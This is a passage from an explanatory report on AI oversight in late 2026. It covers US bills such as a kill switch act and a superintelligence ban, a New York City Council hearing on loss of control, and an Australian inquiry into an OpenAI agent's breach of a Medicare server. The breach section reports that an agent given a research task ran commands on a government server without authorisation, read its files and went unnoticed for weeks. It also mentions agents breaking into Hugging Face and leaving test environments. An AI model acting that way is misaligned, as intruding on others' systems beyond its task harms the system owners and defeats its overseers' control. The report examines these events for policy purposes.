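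With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet this test. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, which requires a system to exceed people across most domains. A second part of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory could safely test for that ability in full, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

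Sanders said he would rather people called him an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel". Of all the federal proposals, his came closest to what someone who expects extinction would logically want, and it had the least chance of passing.

Many supporters of regulation rejected a pause. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that on 8 October Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both said that slowing AI was not an option but backed a kill switch. Members disagreed about the kill switch, however. Senator John Kennedy, who had asked witnesses in 2023 to imagine that AI might kill everyone, now wanted companies to control the switch and the government to keep out (quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, 2026). If the worry is that a company may fail to notice its own agents misbehaving, as happened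 in July, his version leaves the decision with the people most likely to act too late.

### Where the proposals stood in December

By early December Congress had not passed a law in response to the breach or the warnings. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Proposal or action | Status in early December 2026 |
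|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's risk evaluation bill | Not passed. Blumenthal was still asking for support on 30 September |
| Hawley's demand for OpenAI's documents | Deadline passed on 1 October. Full compliance is unconfirmed |
| Sanders's closed briefing | Planned for 16 September, with no public transcript |
| Hawley's liability bill | Announced on 29 September, but not yet introduced at the time of the hearing |
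| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed before January |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not passed. Sanders was still promoting it on the Senate floor |
| Select committee on AI | Undecided |
| White House accord | Signed and voluntary |

Agencies moved faster than Congress. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission had begun its investigation in the summer, so Hawley's hearing did not cause it. The breach is a likelier cause than anything a senator said. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards since then.

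### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about loss of control and how many about electricity bills.

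A select committee would give Congress a place to examine the loss-of-control argument, with its own members and staff. Gallego proposed a bipartisan one in September, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled it out in October. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, while Schumer had not declared a position. The House's answer should come in the rules that members adopt in January, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains.

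More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of three co-chairs. They plan to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what companies choose to tell it. Lieu, who gained power when House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, is drafting a bill on tests, audits and disclosure.

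The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing the most capable models, may change the most. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI with little human involvement. This is close to Kokotajlo's main worry. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had published only a section-by-section outline.

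Loss of control will still have to compete with other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of promised inquiries, and it includes leading Democrats' plans for a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. A scandal over Nvidia and chip sales to China had dominated November, and Congress was considering export controls for the annual defence bill. Democrats also plan inquiries into data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties with the industry, though they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents too.

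The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no agreement on which safeguards should go into a final bill. One analyst suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education in using AI. A bill limited to those topics would probably be easier for Trump to sign, but it would leave out loss of control.

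A bill that the president opposed would be much harder to enact. If the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold for most legislation, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to pass it. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

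## Hearings in New York and Sydney, October 2026

On 5 October 2026 a former Anthropic researcher told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The next day, in Sydney, an OpenAI executive apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee because one of the company's agents had broken into a government website in June. The committee was mostly asking about this past event, and it got plainer answers than the council members, who were mostly asking about what might happen. Some of the best evidence about the breach, however, came from papers the government released seven weeks later.

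### The witnesses in New York

The council sat as a Committee of the Whole, which includes all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. Its speaker, Julie Menin, chaired the session with Carmen De La Rosa. The city presented it as the first hearing of its kind in the country and the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). That claim is overstated, because the US Senate had held its hearing on rogue AI agents five days earlier.

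Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had alarmed Congress in September, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just testified to the Senate, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena (Stan, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, 2026). Menin had written to the heads of five companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy and safety staff instead, and all but Meta agreed only after the council threatened subpoenas (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’*, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would go to court.

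Coxon added that a loss of control "could end in human extinction". Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". These forecasts are hard to compare because people could lose control of AI systems without the systems taking power, and because press reports give no date for either forecast.

Some of the testimony was easier to check. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and that people no longer review it very carefully. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, as Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. METR's investigation had not established when OpenAI first knew, but an OpenAI official was testifying under oath that day, so a member could have asked her for the date. Members could also have tested Coxon's claim by requesting code-review records.

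Kokotajlo also explained why he distrusts the industry's safety work. He said the field was more like psychology than engineering, and warned that a company might believe it had solved a problem when it had only "applied some duct tape that will fall off later".

Menin raised the objection that had dominated hearings in Washington, asking how to balance the development of frontier models against the race with China. Turner replied that misaligned AI could become an adversary to every country, perhaps a stronger one than China. He gave a reason why winning the race might not make America safe, but didn't explain how to persuade China to slow down too.

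### "Flippant at best"

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Shane Cahill of Meta avoided giving a figure and said he did not have the company's evaluation framework to hand, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026).

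Menin concluded that no company could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, and found that troubling. Her concern is fair, since the companies acknowledge a danger they cannot measure. But such probabilities are so unreliable that a number would not have helped her much.

Dwyer also told the council, more usefully, that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make an "extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets any such condition on training. Menin could have asked to see that case for OpenAI's newest model and asked who outside the company had examined it. She could also have asked the companies for figures, such as how many times their agents had left a test environment and how long staff had taken to notice.

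Menin then asked whether the companies would accept legal liability if a model caused serious financial losses, exposed confidential data, injured people or contributed to deaths. Dwyer answered that OpenAI took its responsibility for safety very seriously. Alice Friend of Google said anything illegal without AI remains illegal with it, and supported a comprehensive federal framework. Neither answer settles who would pay if an agent did damage nobody had ordered. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local governments.

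The companies preferred to talk about benefits. Dwyer mentioned cancer treatments. The headline of Edwards (2026), *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, accuses the executives of citing diseases to evade questions about safety.

Members discussed present harms, including discriminatory automated decisions, as well as systems that could become difficult to control, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Several of the bills before them also dealt with present harms.

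### What a city can regulate

Menin, who had introduced ten bills, told Gioino (2026) in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that the council was not looking to stifle innovation. The lead bill would bar businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless it has outside validation and a "kill switch" that a person can operate, as Chen (2026) explains in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The validators would check the system's performance, privacy and safety, and whether it treats some groups worse than others.

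The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both happened before the model involved went on sale. The table gives a rough assessment of whether the main proposals would cover such an incident.

| Proposal | What it mainly addresses | Would it cover a break-in by an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside validation and a kill switch, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | Unsafe or biased products | Probably not, because nobody has sold or deployed the model in the city |
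| City contractors report safety incidents within 24 hours | Suppliers to the city | Only if the developer is a contractor and the rule covers its internal tests |
| Protection for whistleblowers, and a share of fines | Misconduct that companies conceal | Indirectly, if an employee reports it |
| A right to sue over weak safeguards | Harm from jailbreaking and other misuse | Probably not, because no outsider has misused the model |
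| Rules on impersonating officials and on the privacy of chatbot conversations | Present harms | No |

The bill that most closely matched the researchers' warnings would therefore probably miss the kind of incident they cited as evidence, as would the federal AI Kill Switch Act.

The council may also lack the authority to pass these bills. According to World Journal's *紐約市議會推AI監管 擬設「緊急終止開關」、獎勵吹哨者*, the council says the city can enforce them because they apply to companies that have offices in the city and serve its residents. That is a reasonable basis for regulating sales. But New York cities cannot pass laws that conflict with state law, and a developer could argue that the RAISE Act already governs frontier models' safety. In California the question is settled, because SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

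A city's AI rules might also be challenged under federal law. Trump's order against state AI laws relies on arguments about interstate commerce and free speech, as Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* explains, and a company could make the same arguments against a city. For example, a court might consider whether a rule for New York customers in practice dictates how a Californian firm builds a model for the whole country.

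The New York State Assembly (2026) has had a bill since July on third-party checks of whether AI developers comply with transparency and safety requirements. A state bill would avoid the conflict between city and state, though not the federal one.

The council has a much stronger case for acting on the city's own agencies, its contractors and ordinary consumer protection. In an announcement from the New York City Council (2025), Menin said an earlier bill of hers set standards for how city agencies use AI. Her office had listed four city officials to attend the October hearing, including the head of the city's cyber command. The council does not need a theory of superintelligence to ask him whether the city would notice an AI agent in its systems, or to fund improvements if it would not.

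### The Medicare breach

Australia had failed that test in June. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these events using emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

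The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or deleted anything. The damage was apparently small, but the agent had acted outside human direction, since its task was research and nobody had told it to break in. Nobody noticed at the time, so nobody could have stopped it. There is no sign that it resisted correction.

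OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

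So OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The delay in reporting drew more anger, understandably, because it was a choice. The delay in discovery matters more to the argument about loss of control, because a company that needs almost eight weeks to discover what its agent did cannot intervene while the agent is acting.

### Kwon's apology and commitments

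Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to appear before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a 12-member body of Labor, Liberal and independent politicians. Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon began with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

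Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". When members asked why OpenAI had waited, Kwon said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, members also asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers, and he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

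He described several changes and commitments:

- OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, even if it does not fully understand what happened.
- It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 to find other breaches.
- It now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not.
- It is setting up an Australian taskforce on managing the risks of more capable AI.

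As evidence of improvement, Kwon said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, far sooner than 83 days. But faster notice of another hack does not show that OpenAI can keep its agents out of other people's systems. The promise to notify is also limited, because a company can report only what it detects, and outsiders may have no way to find what it missed.

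OpenAI would also welcome a legal duty to report incidents, which the government was considering. For example, a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the news forward by 26 days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have shortened the time before 12 August.

Kwon rightly suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, since someone might deliberately use agents for the same purpose. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

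The inquiry covered more than the breach. In the same series of hearings, musicians, artists and media organisations gave evidence about AI companies' use of their work. The head of the Australian Recording Industry Association feared that artists would be "roadkill" in the rush for a deal.

### What each hearing could establish

Members in Sydney could ask about dates, emails and a particular server, and Services Australia had its own records of most of these. The members still depended on OpenAI to explain what the agent had been trying to do and how many other organisations it had affected. They could hold one company responsible for one event, and its representative accepted the blame, though that had no legal consequences by itself. The government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law, and intent could be a problem if nobody had meant the agent to do it.

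No comparable event had occurred in New York, so Menin could ask only what the companies would do in a hypothetical disaster, and they could reply in generalities. Putting witnesses under oath and issuing subpoenas gave her more formal power over them than a request would have, but SpaceXAI's absence showed that a subpoena may need a court to enforce it.

New facts were also easier to obtain in Sydney. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. Kwon said the share of its computing power used to improve alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, but they can quote it back to the company next year. In New York, much of the researchers' testimony was already public. Kokotajlo had made similar points to the Senate, and Turner had described his dispute with Google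 in a July essay.

A past breach is easier to investigate than a forecast but is less informative about the future, so Kwon's answers can neither confirm nor refute Coxon's estimate. The committee also learned of this breach more than three months after it happened. A legislature that acted only on confirmed incidents would therefore depend on companies to find and report them in time.

### What followed by December

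The ten New York bills were still under consideration after the hearing, and no vote on any of them has been confirmed. The council passed six e-bike safety bills at its 3 December meeting, according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026). Asked there about registering e-bikes, Menin said this was legally a matter for the state. That limit may also be relevant to her AI bills. The outcome of her planned court action against SpaceXAI is also unconfirmed.

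The council did act on a present harm when it voted 44 to 5 on 12 November to pass Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, in which businesses use personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. The city's consumer department would enforce the ban with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, as Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports. The council had held a hearing on the proposal in June, almost five months before the vote (New York City Council, 2026). By December, only two months had passed since the hearing on the AI safety bills, so the lack of a vote does not mean they have failed.

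New York State also acted on documented harms. On 28 October Governor Hochul signed a law against unsafe chatbot behaviour towards children, such as flattering them, encouraging secrecy or pretending to be human. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Associated Press report *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Nothing suggests that the city's hearing prompted the law.

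The Australian government had set up a taskforce before Kwon testified, and it also ordered a rapid review by its agencies. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of correspondence at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The correspondence showed that the government, like OpenAI, had delayed, and that officials worried the company might announce the breach before they were ready. It is unconfirmed whether the committee has published findings on the breach. The incident has strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, which the Labor government may introduce in 2027.
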